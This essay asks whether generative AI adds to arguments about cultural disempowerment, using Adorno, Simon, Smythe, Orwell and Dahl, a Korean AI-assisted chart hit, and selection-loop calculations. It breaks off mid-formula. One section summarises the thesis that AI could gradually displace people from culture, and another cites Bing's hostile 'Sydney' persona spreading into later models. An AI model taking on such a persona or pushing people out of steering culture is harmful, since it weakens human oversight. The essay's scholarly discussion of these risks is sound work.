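# Machine-made versus machine-selected culture: what generative AI adds to the argument for cultural disempowerment

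## Who makes culture, who selects it and who receives it?

A song, story or film reaches its public through three activities. Production is making the work, for example by writing, performing or recording it. Curation, also commonly called selection, is deciding which existing works reach which people. Radio programmers do this, and so does the software that orders a streaming service's home page. Reception is the audience's part, which includes reading, watching and listening, but also passing works on by humming a tune or lending a book. One person can do all three, and for most of history only people did any of them.

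Search engines and social media feeds first brought machines into curation by ranking material for their users. Generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that outputs new text, images, sound or video, has since brought them into production. Long before either change, critics of commercial culture described firms that packaged and ranked human work for profit, and predicted passive audiences and standardised works. A more recent argument is that people could lose influence over culture altogether as AI takes over their part in it. It is an open question whether machine production adds anything to that argument that machine curation had not already added.

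### A song in 1945, in 2015 and in 2026

"Sentimental Journey" was one of the most popular records in the United States in 1945. The bandleader Les Brown composed it with Ben Homer, Bud Green wrote the words, and Doris Day sang it with Brown's band. The band was performing the song before it could record it, because the American Federation of Musicians, the instrumentalists' union, had forbidden its members to make commercial records from August 1942 in a dispute over royalties. The record companies sold off their stockpiles, reissued old recordings and had singers record with vocal groups instead of bands. Columbia Records held out for more than two years before giving in on 11 November 1944, and Brown's band recorded the song nine days later. The union could keep the band from recording because production depended entirely on people.

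People also did the selecting, including the executives who chose what to press and the radio hosts who chose what to play. The record entered the Billboard chart in March 1945, stayed for 23 weeks and reached number one. The war in Europe ended during that run. The song describes a train journey to a well-loved place, and many returning veterans in its audience made it their homecoming theme.

In 2015, as before, people wrote, sang and recorded the songs on a streaming service, but the songs reached listeners in a different way. A service holds far more songs than anyone could sample, so it relies on a recommender system, software that ranks existing items for each user by predicted response. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), a survey by researchers from psychology, anthropology and computer science, describes two standard methods. Content filtering compares the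 attributes of each item with the user's history, so someone who plays slow piano ballads gets another one. Collaborative filtering ignores the attributes and looks for overlap between users. If two listeners have played the same forty songs, and one has also played a ballad that the other has never heard, the system gives that ballad a high score for the other listener without considering its melody or words. It scores every other candidate in the same way and shows the listener the songs with the highest scores.

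The system can only choose from works that already exist. If nobody has recorded a song that would suit a particular listener, it can only offer the nearest thing. It does affect what gets made, but through people's incentives. Platforms often tune their rankings to engagement (clicks, plays, viewing time) because their profits depend on it, and Brinkmann and colleagues note that creators anticipate what will get the widest distribution. A musician who moves the chorus forward so that listeners will not skip the track is responding to a machine, but the musician still makes the change.

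By 2026 a machine could also supply much of the song. On 13 November "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad by a project named MEOMURU, reached number one on the Top 100 of Melon, a major South Korean streaming platform. The project belongs to Glorywave, a duo who have written for Korean singers for a decade. They conceived the song and wrote its lyrics, then used Suno, a commercial music generator, for the melody, arrangement and voice. *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026) reports that the duo afterwards refined the melody and chord progressions and corrected the voice's unnatural Korean pronunciation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* therefore slightly overstates the machine's share when it describes the song as the first composed and sung entirely by AI to top the chart.

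A music generator of this kind is a generative model, a system that outputs new works after training on existing ones. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts a very large collection of works well. A user then supplies a prompt, perhaps some lyrics and a description of a style. The model normally builds a new song step by step, favouring at each step what its parameters make probable, rather than retrieving a stored song. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which combined two familiar concepts into a coherent object when users asked for an armchair in the shape of an avocado. They acknowledge that it is still disputed whether such models can go beyond what people have already put into the training data. For now, the more important point is that a generative model outputs a work, whereas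 a recommender outputs a ranking of works.

Both people and software selected the Korean song. Melon's distribution review rejects tracks made from prompts alone, so the duo's own contribution presumably helped the song pass. People then chose it as background music for their short videos on Instagram and YouTube, though it is hard to say how much those platforms' ranking software spread it further. The song topped YouTube's daily music video chart on 2 September, was at number 29 on Melon by 2 October and was in the top three by 15 October. According to Pyo, it had no established fandom or television promotion, and its lyrics about the gap between the adult one hoped to be and the adult one is appealed particularly to listeners in their thirties and forties.

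On 29 November it also won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television chart show. The Korea Times (2026), in *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate*, reports that it scored 4,997 points, ahead of the girl group ILLIT with 4,834 and the boy band TXT with 4,720. Digital music accounted for 4,883 of the song's points, broadcast airplay for 113 and viewers' advance voting for one. It got none from album sales, social media or live voting. People had evidently played the song a great deal, but almost nobody had supported it in the ways fans support a group. No singer was there to take the trophy, and The Straits Times reported in *AI tops K-pop music chart. Fans aren't applauding* that the usually enthusiastic studio crowd stayed silent.

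One hit by two experienced songwriters is weak evidence about machine-made music in general. In this case people still wrote the words and did the listening, but nobody in Korea has settled who legally made the song. Korean copyright law protects expressions of human thoughts and emotions. In August the Korea Music Copyright Association introduced rules for registering AI-assisted songs with substantial human input, then withdrew them 22 days later. By then or soon after, it had received 892 applications, none of which it has registered.

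### Variation, transmission and selection

Brinkmann and colleagues place changes of this sort in a scheme from cultural evolution, a field that treats culture as information people acquire from one another and studies how it changes over time. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits within a population, the raw material for transmission and selection. Transmission is the passing of traits from one individual to another by observation or teaching, often with losses. Selection is the process by which some traits become more common than others because people adopt them at different rates. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines now act on all three.

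Recommender systems affect selection and transmission, since they alter what people meet and from whom, but they add no variation. Chatbots transmit culture when, for example, a student asks one about the French Revolution instead of a teacher or a book. Generative models add variation, chiefly by recombining what is in their training data. The paper's example of a machine that went further is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that professionals found bizarre. The quality of human players' decisions, as graded by a later program, had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, and then it rose suddenly. Some of the rise came from players copying the program, and some from moves that resembled neither older human play nor the program's own inventions, so AlphaGo had also prompted people to play in new ways. Go may be a poor guide to music, though,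 because AlphaGo improved by playing against itself towards a definite goal, winning, and music has no such goal. Language models, as the paper points out, mainly learn to reproduce what people have written.

Variation, selection and transmission do not line up exactly with production, curation and reception. Variation is close to what producers supply, but selection in the evolutionary sense is wider than curation. It includes what audiences choose to adopt, and even the choices of the human raters whose judgements developers use to train chatbots. Transmission happens through both curation and reception. The narrower sense of selection, meaning curation, is the useful one for comparing machines that choose culture with machines that make it.

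Brinkmann and colleagues offer their list of effects as tentative conjectures. They suggest that machine creativity might make it easier for people to start creative work or might crowd them out of it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, restate the scheme and describe AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture. The older critics wrote only about the second role, gatekeeping.

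### The older critiques and the disempowerment thesis

The German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno coined the term "culture industry" for the planned, standardised manufacture of mass culture for profit. They argued that films and hit songs differed mainly in surface detail, and that audiences came to want what the industry had to sell.

Writers often trace the later idea of an attention economy to the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Critics who use this idea describe media firms as competing to capture attention and sell it to advertisers, and recommender systems as an unusually effective way to do so.

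In both critiques, the industry depends on work that people make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if that dependence ends. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states satisfy human preferences tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people reasonably well served. The paper argues that if AI makes people dispensable, the systems no longer have to serve them, and people's deliberate steering weakens too. On this argument, that could happen without any AI system seizing power or even wanting it.

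They define culture broadly, to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and treat all of these as variants that compete and spread. Earlier technologies changed how culture spread (the printing press), how people created it (the video camera) and how firms tracked it (web analytics). In their view, these technologies remained tools through which people took part in culture, and culture still could not replicate without people. They claim that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human cognition "in all roles it plays in the evolution of culture".

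"All roles" includes receiving culture as well as producing it. Kulveit and colleagues envisage AI systems that consume culture, with human creators catering to them much as creators now cater to recommendation algorithms. They expect several pressures to push in this direction. Generated work is cheap and easy to personalise, AI companions can supply patience and affection that people often cannot get from one another, and individuals lose more by abstaining from AI as more of cultural life passes through it.

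Their most concrete example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the pattern entered the training data of later models, some of which now produce it after a few lines of prompting. They take this as an early case of a cultural strain that machines find easy to reproduce. I agree, but people did the posting and the reporting, so it is rather weak evidence for replacement in every role. The Korean ballad is weak evidence for the same reason.

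Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end states. In one, relative disempowerment, human culture might flourish more than ever while its share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples of North America, who have better tools for traditional art, wider distribution and stronger ties between tribes than before, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human makers would continue to work in niche markets or as directors of machine work, and most people would encounter culture through AI intermediaries. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be far less able to steer culture away from harmful changes.

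Under absolute disempowerment, people lose the benefits as well. In one version, people become irrelevant to producing culture, which changes too fast and becomes too strange for them to understand or enjoy. In another, culture becomes hostile, and people serve as a resource in ideological battles they can hardly follow. This second version relies on the claim that harmful ideologies have always needed living human adherents, a limit that would disappear if AI systems could carry those ideologies instead.

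### What would count as a new prediction

The argument for cultural disempowerment combines claims with quite different origins. The examples given for the warning that AI could exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently are A/B testing (showing users two versions and keeping the one that performs better) and recommendation algorithms. These have already made content more addictive, so the warning describes an existing effect on a larger scale. An ideology that persists without human believers would be a different kind of effect, although it seems to require machine audiences as well as machine makers. A prediction counts as new here if it follows from machine production, does not follow from machine curation of human work, and could turn out false.

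The forecast that AI will make culture more uniform does not, as it stands, show what generative AI adds to the argument for cultural disempowerment. Han and colleagues already derive a risk of homogenisation from curation alone, since ranking algorithms may keep reinforcing whatever users engaged with before. The forecast would have to include some kind of sameness that appears only when machines make the works.

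The musicians' strike suggests a prediction that follows from machine production and that curation gives no reason to expect. A recommender might have helped the record companies of 1943 get more out of their back catalogues, but it could not have given them a new song, as a music generator could have. A similar strike might therefore win musicians less now than it did in 1944. This prediction may be wrong, because listeners may refuse the substitutes, or services may go on rejecting tracks that have no human author.

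Relative disempowerment is harder to falsify. If human culture can flourish and still be marginal, no amount of good human work counts against the claim. Only a measure of shares could, and the share of production may differ from the share of listening. *Daily deliveries keep increasing* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer was receiving about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all uploads. That is a share of production, so it would be compatible with almost nobody listening to those tracks.

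Every claim that generative AI has a new effect also depends on knowing what curation already does, and researchers disagree about that. Brinkmann and colleagues list this question among the open problems of their field, because the effects of ranking algorithms are hard to separate from those of ordinary social learning, institutions and habit. Research on "filter bubbles", the idea that algorithms enclose people in agreeable content, at first treated the algorithm as decisive and has since given more weight to users' own choices.

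## What part did human makers play in the older critiques?

The older critics wrote when people still did all the curation, and they blamed it for much of what later writers have blamed on algorithms. Readers have paid less attention to their views on the people who made the works. Adorno's *On Popular Music* (1941), written with George Simpson's assistance, analyzed the American hit song. Adorno and Horkheimer's *The Culture Industry* (1944), a chapter of their book *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, extended the analysis to film, radio and magazines. Adorno's *Culture Industry Reconsidered* (1963) re-examined the term itself. Adorno did not think that songs came from a factory, although the term "culture industry" probably suggests one to people who know only the phrase.

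### Standardisation and its disguise

Adorno starts from the rule that the chorus of a popular song has thirty-two bars and a melodic range of one octave and one note. He adds that songs come in stock types, such as mother songs, home songs, nonsense songs and laments for a lost girl. He puts most weight on harmony, arguing that each part must begin and end by plainly stating the standard chord scheme. The listener therefore always returns to the same familiar place, and any complications the composer adds in between have no consequences.

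Adorno's test for standardisation is whether one detail could replace another. In Beethoven, he argues, a detail gets its sense from the whole piece, and the C major theme in the introduction to the Seventh Symphony means almost nothing on its own. In a hit song, the opening of the chorus could be swapped for that of countless others without any loss. Standardised music can still be complex. Adorno grants that the Viennese classics are rhythmically simpler than stock jazz arrangements, and that the tune of the hit "Deep Purple" is harder to follow than most of Haydn's melodies. But a listener who already knows the scheme can effortlessly hear a difficult chord in a hit as a decorated version of the ordinary one.

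Adorno uses "pseudo-individualisation" for the small differences that disguise this sameness and give listeners the impression of free choice. His main example is jazz improvisation. The harmonic scheme leaves a soloist few options, he argues, and players soon used them up, so the improvisations became standard as well. He analyses the "break" in early jazz, a short passage that sounds spontaneous, as a disguised cadence, the ordinary formula for closing a phrase. In his view, deliberately "dirty" notes excite listeners only because the ear corrects them to the right ones. He finds pseudo-individualisation in marketing too, where publicity taught listeners to prefer either "swing" or "sweet" music, and either Benny Goodman's band or Guy Lombardo's, though he thought the material was basically identical. Adorno and Horkheimer compare the individuality on offer to Yale locks, which differ by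 fractions of a millimetre.

Much of this depends on Adorno's ear, and his ear for jazz was poor. Robert Kurz, a German Marxist critic who otherwise defends him, thinks he ignored where jazz came from and what was distinctive about it, perhaps because he knew only the commercial show bands. The claims about listeners have a further weakness. A musician can check on paper whether one chorus could replace another, but what the replacement does to a listener's mind is a question for psychology, and Adorno mostly just asserts an answer. In 1963 he conceded that research had produced no airtight case for the regressive effects of particular products, but replied that one could assume them anyway, since steady drops hollow the stone. His assumption is reasonable, but it remains a hunch.

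### Industrial selling, handmade songs

Cars are standardised because identical parts cost less. Adorno saw that this explanation fails for songs, because a song that breaks the pattern costs no more to write than one that follows it. In his account, songs became standardised through imitation. When one song had a great success, competing songwriters copied it in hundreds of others, and over time the most successful forms became standards. A few large agencies then took over these standards and refused to promote anything that departed from them.

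Adorno extends the trade term "plugging", which meant repeating a song until it became a hit, to the whole promotional apparatus of publishers, name bands, radio and film. He claims that they could make a success of any song that met a few minimum requirements. The publisher wants a song that is both basically the same as every current hit and basically different from them, and in practice settles for a conventional song with one trade-mark, such as an odd rhythm or unusual sound colour. Repetition leads listeners to recognise the song, and recognition leads them to accept it.

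This is why Adorno says that production of popular music is industrial only in promotion and distribution, while writing a hit "still remains in a handicraft stage". Composers, harmonisers and arrangers divided the work among them, but he thought they did so partly to look up to date.

In the better-known version of the remark, from 1963, Adorno warns against taking the word "industry" too literally. He says it refers to the standardisation of the product, such as the Western, and to the rationalisation of distribution, "but not strictly to the production process". But he then says that film, which he calls the central sector, does resemble a factory in its division of labour, its use of machines and the separation of its workers from the means of production. Even there, he says, individual forms of production survive. This doesn't reassure him, because he thinks an air of individuality makes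 the whole system easier to believe in.

The 1944 chapter does not fit this neatly. Adorno and Horkheimer write of the "assembly-line character" of the culture industry and call its methods factory-like even in the compilation of hit songs. This could describe the products, since the passage goes on to discuss how interchangeable their parts are and how well that suits advertising, and it includes the hedge "more or less". But they do call the production method synthetic and planned, and I would not explain that away entirely. The texts before and after it are a better guide to Adorno's view because they treat the point directly.

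Generative AI adds something different under each reading. If songs were already coming off an assembly line in 1944, a machine that writes songs only speeds up the line. If people were still writing them one at a time and the sameness came from gatekeeping, then a forecast that culture will become standardised does not depend on machine production, since Adorno derived it without any. But machine production does remove the handicraft that he thought remained.

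In 1941 Adorno argued that the backward, handicraft state of songwriting suited big business very well, because the traces of individual work hid the standardisation, which would provoke resistance if it were obvious. If handicraft disappeared altogether, he wrote, the industry would have to develop "a synthetic means of hiding standardization", and he added that its elements already existed. He does not list them, but the labels and promoted personalities he discusses a little later are likely candidates. So he expected that the industry could replace its human makers if it found another source of apparent individuality. As far as I can see, this is the closest any of the older critics comes to a prediction about machine-made culture, and he predicts very little change.

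Adorno and Horkheimer would also have objected to framing the question around technology. They reject the excuse that mass media must be uniform for technical reasons, and instead blame technology's role in an economy that a few powerful firms control. By the same reasoning, a music generator would standardise songs only if its owners had reasons to use it that way.

### What the makers were for

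Even if gatekeepers did the standardising, the firms still needed gifted people, partly because it takes skill to stay inside an idiom. Adorno and Horkheimer say that the public would sooner forgive a hit song for breaking the rules on length and range than for containing one hidden detail of melody or harmony that did not belong. They think the few people who could meet this standard in every nuance were nearly as subtle as avant-garde artists, and that the industry squandered them. This is the job that a generative model looks best suited to take over, because it learns in training which details are probable in a given style.

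Makers also supplied novelty. According to Adorno and Horkheimer, talent scouts and studio competitions absorbed any spontaneity the radio public showed, and promising performers belonged to the industry long before it displayed them. The industry could also accommodate rebels such as Orson Welles, who could break its conventions because his departures were seen as calculated exceptions that confirmed the rules. Yet the same firms avoided anything untried, and film-makers distrusted any manuscript not backed by a bestseller. They wanted new material only in small amounts, and preferably after someone else had taken the risk.

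Kurz, in *The Culture Industry in the 21st Century*, a talk from 2010 that he later expanded, argues that this dependence has exhausted the industry's sources. He says the firms have never created content of their own because they are indifferent to it, and anything that sells will do. At first they adapted the art of the bourgeois past, from classicism to the early modernists, which was made before the market had fully taken over art. They also drew from time to time on protest movements and subcultures, which Kurz compares to a nature preserve. He thinks both sources lost their relative independence after the Second World War, and that the industry then used them up faster and faster until nothing was left outside it. Even the least talented teenage band, he complains, now aims at the hit parade from the start. He concludes that the industry can only recycle its own products, and compares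 its position to running out of energy reserves.

Kurz does not measure how much outside material remains, and "recycled" is vague enough that Adorno could have applied it to swing. Kurz allows for rare exceptions but does not explain how to tell an exception from the beginning of a new supply. His account of how the industry depends on outsiders is more interesting than his conclusion. If it is right, people outside the industry provide something that nobody inside can, and firms that drove them out would cut off their own supply. Kurz blames production for profit, so his argument does not depend on AI, but AI might speed up the process by making generation cheaper.

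Bruschi and Medeiros (2024), in *A obra de arte na era de sua repetitividade algorítmica*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar premises. They read generative AI through the critics Walter Benjamin and Fredric Jameson, and argue that commercial creative work had already become so repetitive that machines can replace it as easily as any other mechanical job. In their view, AI exaggerates a process that Jameson described before AI existed. They disagree with Kurz about whether human makers were still contributing anything new when the machines arrived. Bruschi and Medeiros infer from a theory of capitalism that human makers were not, without comparing human and machine works. I think this shows at most that the older theory can accommodate generative AI, which is not much evidence that the theory is true of it.

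Makers also came into conflict with the people who controlled the culture industry. Adorno calls this conflict perennial, but he and Horkheimer expected little to come of it. They thought that when experts quarrelled with a sponsor or censor over a film, it was mostly because their business interests diverged. A specialist's reputation might shelter a last remnant of independence, but by the time anyone argued about the film, the firm had already made it acceptable to the authorities. They thought artists had had more room in Germany before Hitler, where public money protected theatres and orchestras and publishers carried respected authors at little profit. They were writing during the American musicians' recording ban, when makers controlled supply for a time, and I suspect they underrated this kind of power.

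In one passage Horkheimer and Adorno come close to the idea of disempowerment. They say that technology has in principle already made the masses redundant as producers, and that the people in charge keep the economy going to protect their own positions, so that workers now appear to be fed by their managers. But the passage is about the economy in general, and they do not apply it to songwriters. They also do not conclude that redundant people's assent could stop mattering, since in their account the culture industry works to keep such people reconciled to their situation. Kulveit and colleagues make the further claim that this assent might stop mattering.

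### Attention, audiences and the price of supply

Makers also cost money, but Adorno and Horkheimer hardly treat this as a problem for the firms. They see lavish budgets as a form of display, and call the loss on a declining star's contract a legitimate expense for the system as a whole. The economics of supply matters more in the two arguments behind the idea of an attention economy.

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits consume lettuce. "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", he wrote, and with it a need to allocate that attention well. In reading notes of the same title, Hapgood (2018) observes that Simon moved the discussion from the supply of information to the attention it uses up, and that the consumer bears more of the cost than is usually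 recognised.

Simon assumes that supply is abundant, and his argument doesn't depend on who or what produces it. If listeners have a fixed number of hours, doubling the number of songs halves the average time available for each, whether people or machines wrote the extra ones. According to the figures Simpson reports for Deezer, 75,000 AI-generated tracks were arriving every day alongside roughly 95,000 others, which alone were more than anyone could listen to.

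Simon did propose a test that separates machines that select from machines that make. He argued that a new information system reduces the demand on people's attention only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it gives out. A recommender that cuts a large catalogue down to thirty songs can pass this test, while a generator that adds songs to the catalogue cannot. But the test concerns the load on the listener, and Simon's remedy for too many songs would be better filtering, whether people or machines had written them.

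Dallas Smythe, a Canadian political economist, was as indifferent to makers as Simon was, though for a different reason. In *Communications: Blindspot of Western Marxism* (1977), he argued that advertiser-funded media sell audiences. An advertiser pays for the attention of people of a known kind, in predictable numbers and at predictable times. The programmes are a "free lunch", like the food that bars once put out to bring in drinkers. Smythe also claimed that audiences work for the advertiser, because they learn what to buy by watching.

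In Smythe's theory, programmes have to be attractive enough to keep an audience and cheap enough to leave a profit, but it hardly matters who makes them. Human makers are therefore a cost to be kept down. The theory would still hold if machines made the programmes, though not if machines were the audience, because advertisers want people who can buy things. It also covers less than Smythe supposed. Graham Murdock replied in 1978 that it neglected cinema, popular music and other businesses that earn much of their money directly from the public. Still, subscription services also gain from cheap supply, and Spotify's commissioning of filler music suggests that the incentive to keep costs down does not depend on advertising.

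### Two machines in fiction

Novelists imagined culture without human makers before the theorists did. In his 1946 essay *The Prevention of Literature*, George Orwell thought that human ingenuity could probably find a way to write books by machine, and he saw a factory process already at work in Disney's films. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party has a device called the versificator, a kind of kaleidoscope, that composes sentimental songs for the proles, the working-class majority, without human intervention. Other machines write novels, though people are still involved, since a committee issues the directive and a Rewrite Squad touches up the result. Julia, the heroine, who looks after the motor on one of these machines, says that the pornography section has only six plots, which it swaps around.

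Orwell thus foresaw production with almost no makers and the kind of standardisation that Adorno described, but he was more hopeful than Adorno about audiences. The hero, Winston, hears a woman singing one of the machine's songs as she hangs out washing, and she sings it so well that the rubbish becomes almost pleasant. She has no part in making the song or choosing what the Party releases, but she still does something with it that the Party did not plan.

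In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), the motive is commercial. Adolph Knipe, a brilliant engineer and failed short-story writer, reasons that grammar follows nearly mathematical rules, so a computer with a stock of words and plots could write fiction. His machine has buttons for the house styles of different magazines and pedals that control the passion in novels. He tells his employer that stories are a product like carpets and chairs, and that nobody cares who makes them if the price is right. They sell the first stories under invented names. Then Knipe travels the country paying established writers never to write again and to let him use their names. Within a year the machine produces at least half of the fiction published in English, and the narrator, a writer with hungry children, is trying not to sign.

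Dahl saw that a firm in a market would still want authors' names after it had stopped wanting their work, a possibility Orwell had no reason to consider. Knipe's contracts are a fair example of the synthetic disguise that Adorno thought the industry would need. In both Dahl's story and Orwell's, however, people decide what the machine should write, and neither machine changes its output in response to how readers or listeners behave.

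### The critics' predictions

A prediction in this list needs human makers if its mechanism would stop working once machines made all the works.

1. Works of a given type come to share a framework and differ only in interchangeable details (Adorno; Adorno and Horkheimer). This does not need human makers. Songwriters set the original patterns by imitating one another, but gatekeepers can enforce them on anyone's work.
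2. Firms give standardised works marks of individuality, so that audiences feel they are choosing freely (Adorno; Adorno and Horkheimer). This does not need human makers either, if Adorno was right that a synthetic disguise could replace them.
3. Promotion and repetition, more than anything in the work, decide what succeeds (Adorno). This does not need human makers.
4. Audiences lose the habit of effortful attention and come to want what the industry supplies (Adorno; Adorno and Horkheimer). This needs human audiences but not human makers.
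5. The industry absorbs makers who deviate and sells their deviation (Adorno and Horkheimer). This needs human makers, because there has to be somebody to recruit.
6. Artists go on quarrelling with the people who control the industry, usually without much effect on the product (Adorno; Adorno and Horkheimer). This needs human makers.
7. The industry uses up the culture that others create outside it and is left recycling old material (Kurz). This needs human makers at the start, and specifically makers who are not yet working for the industry.
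8. As information becomes more abundant, attention becomes scarcer and allocating it matters more (Simon). This needs human recipients but not human makers.
9. Advertiser-funded media treat works as bait and sell the audience, so they favour whatever holds the right people most cheaply (Smythe). This needs human audiences with money to spend, and does not need human makers.

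## What can a system that generates do that a system that selects cannot?

Most of the older critics' predictions would hold whether people or machines made the works, because the critics blamed gatekeepers and markets. Machine production supports a prediction of its own only if a generative model can do something for a platform that a recommender cannot. A generator can supply works that nobody has made yet, but this alone gains a platform little. The larger difference appears when the audience's response to one batch of works shapes the next.

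### The pool and the space around it

Let r(u, x) be the response that a system predicts when user u meets work x, such as the probability that u will play a song to the end. A recommender has a fixed pool P of existing works, and it shows the user

x* = argmax r(u, x), over all x in P,

where "argmax" means the x that gives the largest value. A generator can pursue the same objective over X, the space of all possible works of that kind. For songs, X contains every three-minute recording that a sound file could hold. P lies inside X, so the best work in X must score at least as high as the best work in P, for every user.

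That inequality is certain but of little practical use, because almost everything in X is noise and nobody can search it. A generative model draws samples from a probability distribution concentrated on things that resemble existing works. If a platform only adds these samples to its pool, its recommender simply has more to choose from. The platform can also describe to the model what a particular user seems to want, so that it generates works the pool lacks. Or it can change the distribution itself, by prompting the model with the works that drew the strongest response, or retraining the model on them, and then sampling again. This creates a closed loop in which audience response affects what the system generates next, as happens more slowly when songwriters copy hits.

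### More draws or more rounds

A simple calculation shows how much the loop could matter. Treat the appeal of a work as a single number, and suppose that appeal follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A work that scores 2 is then better than about 98% of works. A recommender with perfect knowledge of appeal would show the best work in its pool, so its performance depends on how good the best of n random works is. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula, which for the top work reduces to

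E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of works that score below x. The term Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that all the other works score below x, and the factor n appears because any of the n works could be the best one. Evaluating the integral numerically gives these values:

| Random works in the pool | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|
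| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Enlarging the pool from 1,000 works to 1,000,000 raises the expected best score by only 1.62. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the expected best of n works as the score that a share 0.5264^(1/n) of all works fall below. This gives 3.22 for 1,000 works and 4.84 for 1,000,000, both slightly too low. The gain is small because the bell curve thins out so fast at the top that a work a thousand times rarer is only moderately better. Luck matters about as much as the size of the pool. According to Grossmann, the best of 1,000 draws falls between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases, so a lucky pool of 1,000 can beat a typical pool of 10,000.

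Doubling a pool of a million works adds only about 0.14 to the best score, which counts against the idea that machine production gets its power from volume. Deezer's daily intake of AI-generated tracks would therefore do little for a listener who already gets the best of a huge catalogue, even if those tracks were as good as the rest of it.

Now suppose the platform works in rounds. It generates 1,000 works, keeps the top 1%, whose average score is 2.67, and generates 1,000 new works from those ten. The new works keep, on average, half of the winners' advantage over their own batch, so the second batch averages 1.33. If every batch varies as much as the first, the top 1% of the second batch average 4.00, and each new batch averages 1.33 more than the one before. The third batch therefore averages 2.67, the fourth 4.00 and the fifth 5.33.

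By then, four rounds of selection have added about 5.3 standard deviations, and the platform has judged only 4,000 works. An average work in the fifth batch is as good as the best of roughly twelve million random ones. Animal and plant breeders calculate the gain per generation in the same way, by multiplying the parents' advantage by the share of it that offspring inherit. The result does not depend much on that share being one half. If it were only 15%, the best of the fifth batch would still match the best of a million random works.

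### Why a real loop might stall

The calculation assumes that variety never runs out. Works generated from the same ten winners will probably resemble one another, and selection cannot raise the average if they are all alike. If the standard deviation halved with every round, the average would rise by 1.33, then 0.67, then 0.33, and would never pass 2.67. The platform would do better to stop after the first batch and keep its best work, which scores 3.24 on average. Whether a loop beats a large pool therefore depends on how much variety remains after each round.

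It also assumes that appeal has no ceiling. But a click-through rate cannot exceed 100%, listeners have limited time, and people tire of what they hear too often, so new songs modeled on past hits may do poorly. And it assumes that the platform can measure appeal directly, when in practice the platform has only clicks or a model's prediction of clicks. Some works reach the top 1% because these measures overstate their appeal, so a generator that learns from the top 1% learns partly from measurement errors.

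*Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes a music experiment that ran long enough to show a stall. Its program, DarwinTunes, kept a population of short audio loops, combined pairs of them and introduced random changes. Over 2,513 generations of about twenty loops each (50,480 in all), 6,931 listeners rated the loops, and the ratings decided which ones reproduced. The listeners' taste shaped music that nobody composed. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, an article on whether changing musical taste counts as cultural evolution, notes that the loops moved towards the harmonies and rhythms that people commonly find pleasing in Western pop.

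The BEACON Center, whose members study evolution partly through computer programs, reported that the loops' appeal rose significantly at first but quickly flattened. It suggested that this was because combining two parents tended to break up good pairings of chords and rhythm. Inside Science, a news service, reported that the changes had noticeably diminished about a third of the way through and that the music appeared to have stopped evolving, although MacCallum's team was altering the program to get it off the plateau. More than two thousand generations achieved far less than the worked example would predict.

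DarwinTunes changed its loops at random, which may be why it did badly. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* summarises a published reply to the experiment, which argued that real music develops through guided transformation, in which a musician changes a tune with some idea of what will work. A trained generative model falls somewhere between the two. It has learned what usually follows what, so its changes are not random, and it probably preserves good combinations better than DarwinTunes did. But it learned this from existing music, and nobody has run such a model for thousands of rounds with human listeners.

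In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), Lee, Samson and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used a language model to rewrite advertising text over a few rounds. The language model wrote alternatives to an existing text, and a second model, trained on the results of past advertising experiments, ranked them. The language model then identified what distinguished the higher-ranked ones and wrote new versions. Another ranking model, trained on separate experiments, graded the results but did not influence the writing.

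After one round, the median new text scored above 91% of the first batch. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would be a gain of 1.34 standard deviations, almost exactly the gain per round in the worked example. But the gain shrank with further rounds. According to the independent grader, the average gain over the first batch was 0.355 after one round, 0.221 after two and 0.160 after three. Scores from the model that steered the writing still rose slightly in the second round, so the text was by then improving only in ways that this one model rewarded. Even the first gain was modest in practice, since a difference of 0.3 on this scale means that the new text would win about 57% of comparisons with the old.

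This is fairly good evidence against a loop that keeps using the same model of its audience. It doesn't show what would happen if people responded to each new batch and the ranking model learned from their responses before the next round.

### Teaching a model to write what people click

Companies have already used audience response to retrain generators, mostly in advertising. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on ads they have written, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes how Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a new model for it. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it more often produces outputs that earn a high reward, and the reward came from clicks.

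They began with old advertisements for which the advertiser had tried several texts while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times people saw the advertisement) counted as the better one. From these pairs they trained a reward model, which gives any piece of advertising text a score. They then adjusted the language model to maximise

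r(x, y) − β·KL − α·length(y),

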